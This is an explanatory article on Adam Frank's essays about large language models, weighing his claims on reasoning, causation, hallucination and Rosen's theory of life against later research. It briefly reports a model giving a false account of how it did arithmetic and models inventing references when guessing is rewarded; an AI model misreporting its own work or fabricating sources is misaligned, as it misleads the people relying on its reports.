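# Adam Frank's Big Think essays on ChatGPT, large language models and AI hype

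## Adam Frank, his column and the essays on AI

Adam Frank (born 1962) is an astrophysicist and science writer at the University of Rochester in New York State. Between February 2023 and February 2026, he published at least five essays related to artificial intelligence in his column, 13.8, at the online magazine Big Think. Most of them are about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program that ChatGPT and other chatbots run on. Frank believes that LLMs predict text without reasoning and experience nothing, and that living things differ from machines in a way that matters to any claim about machine minds. He does not expect a machine to become conscious, but he worries about companies releasing these systems carelessly and people adapting themselves to what the systems can do.

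### Frank and 13.8

Adam Frank's University of Rochester profile lists a doctorate in physics from the University of Washington in 1992, positions at Leiden and Minnesota, and a post at Rochester since 1996. He studies how stars form and evolve, largely through computer simulation. He also works in astrobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, and one of his papers is about whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that had vanished long before ours. He comments on space for CNN, advised Marvel on *Doctor Strange*, and has written several popular books.

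None of this is AI research. Frank has firsthand experience with simulation, which is relevant when he discusses whether a computer could reproduce what a cell does. He relies on philosophers and theoretical biologists, whom he names, when he writes about minds and experience.

He founded 13.8 with Marcelo Gleiser, a theoretical physicist at Dartmouth College. The name is the age of the universe in billions of years. Frank had earlier written for a blog at the American broadcaster NPR called 13.7, after an older estimate. AI takes up a small share of his Big Think column. The author page, Big Think's *Adam Frank*, also lists pieces on a drone bound for Saturn's moon Titan, the atmosphere of a distant planet, an observer-centred reading of quantum mechanics, the video game *Alan Wake 2* and a childhood in 1970s New Jersey.

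The pieces are short essays for general readers. "Stop saying that ChatGPT 'hallucinates'" is under a thousand words long and has no footnotes, data or experiments. Frank starts from something people commonly say, explains a concept he thinks they have missed, and gives his own view. The essay on the philosopher Hans Jonas is about twice as long and mostly follows a single chapter of a book. Both essays contain many claims without the support a journal referee would ask for, and a reader who wants the whole argument has to piece it together from several columns.

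### The essays on AI

- **2 February 2023, "What kind of intelligence is artificial intelligence?"** Frank argues that chatbots are prediction machines, his name for systems whose output comes from statistical associations in their training data, and that prediction of this kind is not reasoning.
- **Spring 2023, "I signed the 'pause AI' letter, but not for the reasons you think."** Frank explains why he put his name to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model then at the front of the field.
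- **23 February 2024, "Stop saying that ChatGPT 'hallucinates'."** At Big Think Frank objects to the usual word for a chatbot's false statements and invented sources, on the ground that only something that perceives can hallucinate.
- **30 May 2024, "Even the smartest AI likely won't be 'alive.' Here's why."** Frank asks whether a computer could ever capture what a living thing does, and takes up an argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) that it could not.
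- **February 2026, "Why organisms are more than machines."** Frank presents Jonas's case, from a book of 1966, that metabolism sets living things apart from everything else in the universe.

Mind Matters, a news site on natural and artificial intelligence, soon covered both of the 2024 essays. Its *Astrophysicist* (2024) quoted the first at length the same month it appeared, and Mind Matters (2024) discussed the Rosen essay in June.

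The Rosen essay came out twenty-one months before the one on Jonas, so four of the five essays deal with the AI of 2023 and early 2024. The fifth, *Why organisms are more than machines*, appeared in *Biology's New Era* (2026), a monthly Big Think issue on biotechnology, and AI is more its starting point than its subject. Frank opens by complaining about "the age of maximum AI hype", meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. He mentions technical reasons to doubt that superintelligence is imminent but doesn't explain them, then turns to Jonas and returns to AI only in the last paragraphs.

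### How a large language model works

Frank bases his case on a description of how LLMs work. An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. In his essay on hallucination, Frank writes of correlations between "symbols, such as the letters that make up words". Tokens are usually bigger than letters, but the difference matters little to his argument.

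Training starts with a program whose internal numbers, its parameters, are random. Engineers run a huge amount of text through it. At each point in the text, the program computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and an automatic procedure calculates a penalty by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right token. A probability of 90 per cent results in a penalty of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and a probability of 1 per cent results in −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The procedure then shifts all the parameters, often many billions of them, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the program is very good at continuing text.

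The finished program answers a question using the same calculation, without changing its parameters. Frank's example is the phrase "It was a dark and stormy…". It begins one of the most quoted opening sentences in English fiction, so "night" gets by far the highest probability. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, include only four candidates.

| Next token | Probability | At temperature 2 | At temperature 0.5 |
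|---|---|---|---|
| night | 90% | 65% | 99.4% |
| evening | 6% | 17% | 0.4% |
| day | 3% | 12% | 0.1% |
| sea | 1% | 7% | 0.01% |

The program now draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, so it doesn't always pick the most likely one. A setting called the temperature adjusts the probabilities. The program raises each one to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the program picks less likely tokens more often. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains that some of these less likely choices make the language more creative and human-sounding.

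If the draw gives "night", the program adds it to the phrase and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. The next draw might then give a comma or a full stop. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

A program with only this training handles conversation awkwardly. It may follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further, in two main ways.

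In one training method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers fit a second program to predict those marks, then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher with that program. This turns a program that continues text into one that replies politely and turns down certain requests.

The other way uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass a set of tests. The LLM makes many attempts at each task, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the token sequences that led to right answers more likely. Developers now use this method heavily for mathematics and programming.

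The model still produces its output one token at a time throughout these stages, and *Scientific American* is right to call token-by-token prediction the idea beneath the technology. But the source of the probabilities changes. After the first stage, they reflect which words tend to follow which in the training text. By the end, they also reflect what human raters preferred and which answers passed the checker, and a correct solution to a new problem need not resemble the most likely continuation of anything on the internet. "Prediction machine", in Frank's sense, therefore fits the first stage best. How much that weakens his argument depends on whether he means how the model produces its output or where the probabilities come from.

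Frank calls it an achievement of the highest order that chatbots work as well as they do, though in the same essay he denies that they know anything.

### Before ChatGPT

Some of Frank's views are much older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Others are not, and the earliest piece points the other way. In 2011 Frank marked on the NPR blog the death of John McCarthy, the computer scientist who created the programming language Lisp and used it for one of the first chess programs. *Intelligent Design* began by asking what will happen when our machines wake up. Frank described two familiar futures, one in which intelligent machines cure cancer and build starships, and another in which they try to wipe us out. He reported that many AI researchers could see both as possible, and allowed that machine intelligence might turn out so unlike ours that neither picture would fit. He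 concluded that humanity would certainly have to learn to share the world with its "silicon children".

In his short column on the death of a pioneer, Frank assumed that machines would eventually wake up. He may have been passing on what people in the field believed, and such a column leaves little room for a considered theory of mind. Still, the assumption is hard to reconcile with his essays of the 2020s. By February 2024 he was calling the danger of AI making people "less human" far greater than that of "robots waking up and taking over".

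The worry about people goes back to at least 2014. Frank (2014), in *Dreaming in Code*, reviewed the physicist Michio Kaku's *The Future of the Mind* for the *New York Times Book Review*. He credited Kaku with raising ethical problems with the technologies in the book, but thought he had missed one completely. Frank argued that once a new technology is in use, it changes what people take to be real and what they care about. A society that gets used to treating minds as "meat-computers" could in time stop noticing, or caring about, anything else in them.

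That claim is about how a metaphor affects the people who adopt it. It could be true even if brains were computers of a kind, and whether or not any machine ever becomes conscious. Ten years later, in the essay on hallucination, Frank used the same phrase when he reminded readers that he had told them before that they are not meat computers. This denial is a stronger claim than his earlier warning about the metaphor, and it needs its own argument.

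Between the two, in September 2018, Frank wrote "AI Might Not Kill Us, But It Will Make Us Excruciatingly Boring" for THINK, the opinion section of NBC News. He has remained more concerned that AI will make people boring than that it will kill them.

Frank explains the philosophy behind the essays most fully in *The Blind Spot: Why Science Cannot Ignore Human Experience*, which he wrote with Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson and which MIT Press published in March 2024. The blind spot is science's habit of leaving out the experience on which it depends. Someone has to see, measure and care before there can be any data, and the three writers think that scientists then mistake their abstractions for the whole of reality. Mind Matters described the blind spot more narrowly, as the assumption that a chatbot's processing of data is equivalent to human experience. For Frank, that assumption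 is one instance of a much older habit, and the book's criticism extends well beyond AI. Rochester's profile page, for example, links the neglect of experience to the mindset that led people to ignore climate change.

### On the radio, 2023 and 2026

Frank has discussed AI twice on WXXI, the public broadcaster in Rochester, once near the start of the period and once near the end. The first appearance was in March 2023, a few weeks after the first Big Think essay. The programme's notes, WXXI News' *Astrophysicist Adam Frank on the nature of intelligence*, quote him on the early AI researchers, who hoped to build machines that thought like people. "That is not what happened," he wrote. The conversation covered the new "AI summer", a period of money and enthusiasm in the field, and what it might lead to.

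Frank returned on 5 October 2026 as a guest on *Connections with Evan Dawson*. By then LLMs could do much that they could not in 2023. *Coming up* (Dawson, Mack and Williams, 2026) announced that he would explain why he thinks most conversations about AI are misguided and where he thinks the focus should be. According to *An astrobiologist doubts AI's capacity to think* (Dawson, Mack and Williams, 2026), his position is that people should think of AI as a software product, not as human.

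The doubt about whether AI thinks appears in the broadcaster's headline, and it is a bolder claim than the summary's description of AI as a software product. Frank could accept almost any advance in what LLMs do and still call AI a software product, because the term describes what kind of thing AI is, and a product can be very good at its work.

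## Prediction and reasoning: is a language model intelligent?

Frank's first essay on chatbots, "What kind of intelligence is artificial intelligence?", came out two months after the release of ChatGPT. He passes on a description of the program that he had heard, "auto-complete on steroids", and his argument amounts to a defence of it:

1. Machine learning fits curves to data.
2. A fitted curve captures associations, meaning which things tend to occur together.
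3. Human intelligence is general because people find causes.
4. So machine-learning systems, ChatGPT included, do not reason.
5. So the methods behind them will never produce general AI, a machine that could take on nearly any intellectual task a person can.

Frank cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl on causation. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, largely for developing methods that let machines reason with probabilities. He later decided that probabilities were not enough. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him as saying that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting".

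Frank also thinks human reasoning is "never blind", while the workings of a trained network are opaque. He calls the systems "brittle" and has doubts about self-driving cars. His main argument takes a sound point from Pearl but has a gap where he applies it to programs that learn from text.

### Seeing and doing

A barometer, an example Pearl uses himself, helps illustrate his point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. The low reading and the storm occur together because they share a cause. Here are invented records for a hundred days, assuming the barometer tracks the pressure perfectly.

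| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal reading | 4 | 76 | 80 |

Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability P(storm | low reading) = 16/20 = 0.8. Now suppose someone opens the case every morning and forces the needle down. This doesn't change the air pressure, so storms still come on 20 days in a hundred, which Pearl writes as P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.2. The calculation weights the chance of a storm at each pressure by how often that pressure occurs and adds the results: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.2.

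The table alone does not contain the second answer. If barometers caused storms, the records could be identical, but forcing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.8. A program that had only the table could forecast storms well for years and still be unable to determine whether barometers cause them.

Pearl arranges such questions on a "ladder of causation", with seeing on the bottom rung and doing on the second. The top rung holds counterfactuals, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the barometer needle had stuck at "fair". In general, data from one rung cannot settle questions on a higher one, and Pearl is right to call this mathematics rather than opinion.

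### What text contains

Frank's conclusion follows only if an LLM's training data sits on the bottom rung. The table does, but it is doubtful that text does. Text includes explanations that tampering with a barometer does not bring rain, and repair manuals, laboratory reports and novels often describe people doing something and finding out what happens.

Pearl himself accepted this seven months after Frank's essay. He told Mackenzie (2023), in the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold "because the data is text", which may carry information about the upper rungs. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen would have lived if one had not fired. After some prompting, it gave what he called an A+ answer, that the other rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway.

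Pearl kept his general view. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. In January 2026, according to a published summary of the Making Sense with Sam Harris episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he still held that more data and computing power would not take LLMs to general AI. So Pearl still holds something close to Frank's conclusion, but he has dropped one of the steps Frank used to reach it.

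In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested whether a small program trained only to predict the next token could build a causal model. They invented 59,049 systems of four linked variables and wrote text about them in a made-up language. Some strings recorded what happened when someone set a variable to a chosen value, and others gave worked answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the systems, the program saw only the records. It still answered counterfactual questions about those systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer.

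They then found that they could identify many of the links in a given system from the program's internal activity. When they altered one link there, the program's answers changed to match the altered system. This is a toy program, and it had plenty of worked examples from other systems to learn from, but it does have a causal model, which it acquired by predicting text.

Data about interventions do not guarantee this result. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes models trained on invented worlds where two quantities seem to move in opposite directions although one raises the other. As the share of interventional data rose from none to all across six levels, accuracy about the direction of the effect showed no steady gain, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

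Training on checkable tasks can also let an LLM act and see the results, such as by running its code and reading the error messages. In 2023, Pearl put this kind of learning at "level one and three-fourths". He thought a program could learn from many games which of two chess moves works better, but could infer nothing about a third move it had never tried. Experiments could test whether current models can go further.

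### Tests of causal reasoning

Suppose a damp ceiling could come from a burst pipe or an overflowing bath. If the ceiling is damp and you learn that the bath overflowed, a burst pipe becomes less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away. If nobody has looked at the ceiling, learning that the bath overflowed shouldn't change your estimate of whether a pipe burst. People explain away too little in the first case, and in the second they let one cause affect their estimate of the other.

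In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than twenty LLMs eleven problems with this structure and compared their answers with those of 48 undergraduates. Most of the LLMs explained away much more strongly than the students and kept the two causes separate, as the rules of probability require. The researchers also replaced the familiar terms with random strings of characters to test whether the models were relying on what they knew about the world. Adding irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, but letting them reason step by step largely restored it.

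A smaller, earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when Frank was writing. GPT-3.5 showed no explaining away, and the researchers suggested that it reasoned "associatively", so Frank may well have been right about the ChatGPT of that time. GPT-4o and Claude 3 came closer to the correct pattern than people did.

These problems state the causes in the question, so they test whether a model can use causal knowledge, not whether it can discover it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery. In its simulated laboratory, crystals have properties, such as temperature, that affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency through hidden equations. A model receives earlier measurements and may adjust one crystal to see what happens. It must then predict the frequency of a second crystal and say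 what causes what. The equations are new each time, so the model cannot answer from memory.

With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time, but its account of the causes scored only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented links. This illustrates the barometer problem well and fits Frank's argument. When the model could experiment as well as observe, its predictive accuracy fell to 80 per cent but its score for the causes rose to 0.80. It was working out causes by intervening, which Frank does not allow for in his argument.

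It was not especially good at this, and its accuracy dropped to 64 per cent with seven variables. Yang and colleagues also found that models typically used only about half of their permitted experiments, and that failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the model's own data. Adding a step in which the model checked its hypothesis against the evidence raised accuracy on a four-variable version from 48 to 60 per cent.

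Models also have trouble with looser questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 "what if" questions, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. The answers often skipped causal steps or drifted from the imagined premise. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers and gave credit only for links they spelled out, so the exact score doesn't mean much. It is also hard to guess how a good historian would score.

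### Blind reasoning and opaque machines

Many psychologists would disagree with Frank's remark that human reasoning is "never blind". *Stranger than Fiction* recounts a classic experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they gave reasons other than its position.

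In a later experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Participants pointed out the swap only 13 per cent of the time, and otherwise mostly gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that the participants were fooled. In their version, with 64 participants, pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything. Many people may notice the swap and keep quiet, although the data on unreported swaps came from few participants.

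*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is more favorable to Frank. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the weights inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, and participants did better than observers who had seen all their choices. Participants were much less accurate about the method they had used to combine the features. So people often know why they chose something, but "never blind" is too strong.

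Machines have become less opaque. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places edits to a model's internal features on the second rung of his ladder.

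The same researchers found that the model, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, gave a wrong explanation of its own behavior. It added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but its explanation, when they asked for one, was the school method of carrying the one.

Language models are still far from transparent. The Anthropic team said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wants much more work of this kind, but said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she doesn't think anyone has worked out the right way to do it. Frank was right that LLMs are opaque, but that doesn't show that they don't reason, since a person's reasoning is hard to inspect too.

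### Frank's forecast since 2023

Three years of progress have made the "never" look less likely, though they cannot refute it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version that a computer can check line by line.

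By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when one polynomial map can undo another. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

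These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems do not reason, unless "reason" means only causal reasoning. Pure mathematics doesn't involve cause and effect, so a model's proof is little evidence of whether it can tell causes from associations. Programming is a better test, because fixing a fault requires working out which change will make a difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put this at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025 on METR's largely software-based tasks.

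The description "brittle" has held up better. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, much as the models in the crystal laboratory stopped experimenting too soon.

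*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86 per cent. Most of the errors involved reading images, and the questions were developed from ones that some model had already got wrong, so they aren't a fair sample of everyday use. Still, a person who could prove new theorems would not normally have this trouble with easy questions.

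Frank's doubt about self-driving cars looks weaker now than when he wrote. By the summer of 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for, so they do not show that a machine can drive wherever a person can.

### Unlike a mind, or unable to reason?

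Frank conflates the claim that LLMs work differently from human minds with the claim that they therefore cannot do what reasoning does. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* reports that matching the complexity of one biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. In the same article, Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist at Newcastle University, says that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a brain does. Another neuroscientist, Thomas Naselaris, sees the same differences as a sign that people are "discovering new routes to intelligence".

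Mitchell accepts the difference but doesn't draw Frank's conclusion. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she describes models that do advanced mathematics but stumble on a simple sum about kiwis when told that five of them were rather small. She calls AI an alien kind of intelligence, but she told Quanta Magazine that she considered it creative when an AI proof connected two areas of mathematics to settle an old problem of Paul Erdős's. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that look odd to us. They therefore consider a silly mistake weak evidence about what else a system can do.

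Frank needs a reason to think that only the human way of reasoning works before he can go from "unlike us" to "unable to reason". Pearl's mathematics would provide one if LLMs learned from associations alone, because its limits apply to any learner, brain or machine. But LLMs learn from text, and increasingly from the results of their own actions. Without that support, the difference between an LLM and a person is a reason to test the LLM carefully, but we can't predict the results from it.

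The essay seems to have drawn no significant direct reply. A declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raises related concerns, although it is not about Frank. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and the other medallists (September 2026) objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Frank thought that the machines could not reason, but the medallists' objection would stand even if the machines reasoned perfectly, because it is about whether mathematicians come to understand anything new.

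## Experience and life: why Frank says no one is inside a chatbot

A program could reason well and still experience nothing. Frank took up the question of experience in February 2024, in his Big Think essay on the word "hallucination". His argument has five steps:

1. A hallucination is a false perception, so only something that perceives can have one.
2. Perception requires a body and a lifeworld, a term from phenomenology for the world as a living subject already experiences it, before any theory.
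3. An LLM has neither. It has statistical correlations between symbols.
4. So an LLM that invents a source is not hallucinating.
5. Nor is it making a mistake, because "it doesn't know anything about the world".

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a paper on Roman history, and the paper cites a book that doesn't exist. In Frank's view, the only mistake is the student's, for using a chatbot to find out about the world.

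### The word "hallucination"

Many people share Frank's dislike of the word "hallucination". In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, Tshilidzi Marwala (2025) calls it a lazy metaphor that makes a predictable fault sound mysterious and excuses developers from responsibility. He prefers "model confabulation" or "data-driven fabrication". Confabulation is also a psychological term, for false memories that some patients produce without meaning to deceive, but it doesn't imply perception as "hallucination" does. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, keeps "hallucination" but stresses that no belief or intention lies behind the output.

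Mind Matters agreed with Frank. The Discovery Institute, an American think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, publishes the site. Mind Matters added the example of chatbots that claimed, with bogus references, that Russia had sent bears into space.

Someone can give up the word and still think a chatbot knows things. Frank's fifth step is much more contentious than his first four.

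### Does a model know anything?

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces false answers to the way developers train and test models. A program can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from his name. If it has to complete a sentence about that birthday, it will produce some date anyway, so errors would appear even if every statement in the training data were true. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none got the title or the year right.

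Most tests then reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

This account doesn't involve perception, which fits Frank's argument. A related mathematical theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala involves neither perception nor truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), the theory defines a fact as any statement in the body of documents from which the training data come. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

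But models do have internal states that roughly track what they have information about. The Anthropic researchers who swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku also found activity that makes the model decline to answer by default, and other activity, triggered by familiar names, that suppresses the refusal. When they asked which sport an unknown man called Michael Batkin played, the model responded that it couldn't tell. When they switched on the activity that familiar names trigger, it responded that he played chess.

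The same mechanism can produce invented references, Frank's example. Haiku recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which was enough to suppress the refusal, and credited him with a well-known paper he didn't write. The model had information about Karpathy but not about his papers, and its check was too crude to distinguish between the two.

When Frank claims that an LLM knows nothing about the world, he evidently means that it contains no subject for whom things are true or false, since he goes on to write that "there is no one in there to know anything about anything". These findings don't refute that claim, though they would if knowing something only took reliable information that guides what a system does. His case depends on LLMs having no experience, and evidence about their errors can't settle whether they have any.

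### The blind spot and the chatbot

Frank's reason for denying that chatbots have experience comes from *The Blind Spot*. He counts information processing among the abstractions the book warns about. People arrived at this concept by leaving out most of experience, so it is a mistake to then say that experience is information processing. He thinks people make this mistake when they say that a chatbot hallucinates.

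Suppose Frank is right that no description in terms of information captures experience. A description of a brain in terms of cells and electrical signals doesn't capture it either, yet people with brains have experiences. So his argument removes one reason for thinking that a chatbot has experience, namely that it processes information as a brain does, but it gives no reason to think the chatbot has none. For that he needs an account of which physical things have experience, and the obvious place to look is in what makes something alive.

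### Rosen's closed loop

In May 2024, Frank asked at Big Think whether a computer could capture life, "sentient or not". Robert Rosen had argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that it could not. His argument started from two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. The material cause of a tree is the carbon, oxygen and other substances in it. Its efficient cause, as Rosen used the term, is whatever builds and maintains the tree.

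Frank illustrates the difference between organisms and machines with a single-celled animal. Its membrane keeps the cell alive by letting in only certain molecules, and the cell makes the membrane. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient cause, because the processes that make and maintain it come from within. Frank compares this closure to addition, in which two real numbers always sum to another real number. A machine's efficient cause comes instead from the people who build it.

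Rosen expressed the idea in what he called a metabolism-repair system. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (Siekmann, 2017) describes the simplest version, which has three maps (rules that turn one thing into another).

- Metabolism, f: A → B, turns the materials A that a cell takes in into the products B. One can think of f as the cell's enzymes.
- Enzymes wear out, so a repair map, Φ: B → H(A, B), uses the products to make a new f. H(A, B) is the set of all maps from A to B, and f is one of them.
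- The repair map wears out too, so a replication map, β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B)), uses f to make a new Φ.

Something must now restore β, and so on, apparently without end. Rosen avoided this regress by letting one of the cell's own products, B, take the place of β. In shorthand, f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f and B(f) = Φ, so B, f and Φ each produce one of the others, and only A comes from outside.

Siekmann thinks Rosen made this last step harder than it is. A mathematician can choose any map that turns f into Φ and assign it to a member of B. But closure is then an assumption about organisms that biologists would have to test, not something Rosen derived from metabolism and repair. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) write in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* that nobody disputes the general idea that an organism must make its own catalysts. They say the argument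 is over Rosen's further claim that no computer can simulate such a system.

Frank adds that even a machine that could repair itself would be following a human's plan. This confuses who designed a system with what maintains it now, and closure concerns only the second. A cell didn't design itself either, since it inherited its genes.

### The dispute over Rosen's proof

Frank argues that computers differ from cells because no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, makes its own head, the part that reads and writes symbols on a tape. But a computer can simulate many things that are unlike it, so Rosen needed to prove that it couldn't simulate a closed system.

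Chu and Ho reconstructed Rosen's proof in their 2006 paper, *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*. In the version Rosen used, f turns A into B and also turns B into Φ. Rosen assumed that in a machine each of these jobs belongs to a separate part. So f must split in two, and Φ must split as well to maintain both halves. One half of Φ then has nothing to maintain it. Adding more parts only repeats the problem, so the loop never closes, and Rosen concluded that no machine can be a closed system.

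Chu and Ho objected that ordinary machines don't meet this assumption. They imagined two identical grids of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life, with only one grid running a program. Whether a cell helps carry out the program depends on what the rest of its grid is doing, so nobody can tell from the cell alone. If machines don't keep each job in its own part, Rosen's contradiction doesn't show anything about how they differ from organisms.

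A. H. Louie, who defends Rosen, declared this argument "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007) report in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* that he mainly objected that Rosen had proved his result mathematically, so no counterexample could exist, and that they had defined Rosen's "mechanism" wrongly. They replied that a valid counterexample would show the proof to be wrong, and that their argument didn't need the disputed half of the definition. They did not call their own case definitive.

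Louie also pointed out that Rosen had said life was noncomputable, but not that artificial life was impossible. This matters for Frank's argument because, even if Rosen's proof is sound, chemists might still build a living cell, though no one could make one out of software.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, tried to write the loop as a program. They used the lambda calculus, a notation in which a function can act on other functions, including itself, and which can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Substituting Rosen's equations into one another leaves a single requirement:

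f = ((f A) f)(f A)

Here (f A) means f applied to A. The right-hand side is a recipe, G, that turns f into a function, so we need an f that G leaves unchanged. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that produces such an f for any recipe, because YG = G(YG). Setting f = YG solves the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. The result is a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first. It might run forever, but its text is finite, and programmers use this kind of recursion all the time.

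Mossio and colleagues concede to Rosen that "life itself" is not computable in one sense. A simulation turns the cell's causes into data, but the computer's hardware runs the simulation, and no program builds that hardware. The researchers also doubt that closure captures everything about life, and think a richer definition might prove hard to compute.

Other researchers think the problem is how Rosen treats time. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen treats living systems as unchanging and independent of what they are made of. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, think that apparent paradoxes of self-reference disappear once one describes the loop as a process. For example, a cell's membrane today helps make the enzymes that will repair it tomorrow,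 so nothing has to exist before itself. But they think existing methods are poor at modelling systems that change their own rules.

Frank's verdict on Rosen's claim is "It's not clear", though he is rooting for it. He also thinks it is significant that nobody has definitively disproved it. But Rosen presented the claim as a mathematical result, so his supporters need a proof that other specialists accept, and after more than thirty years they don't have one.

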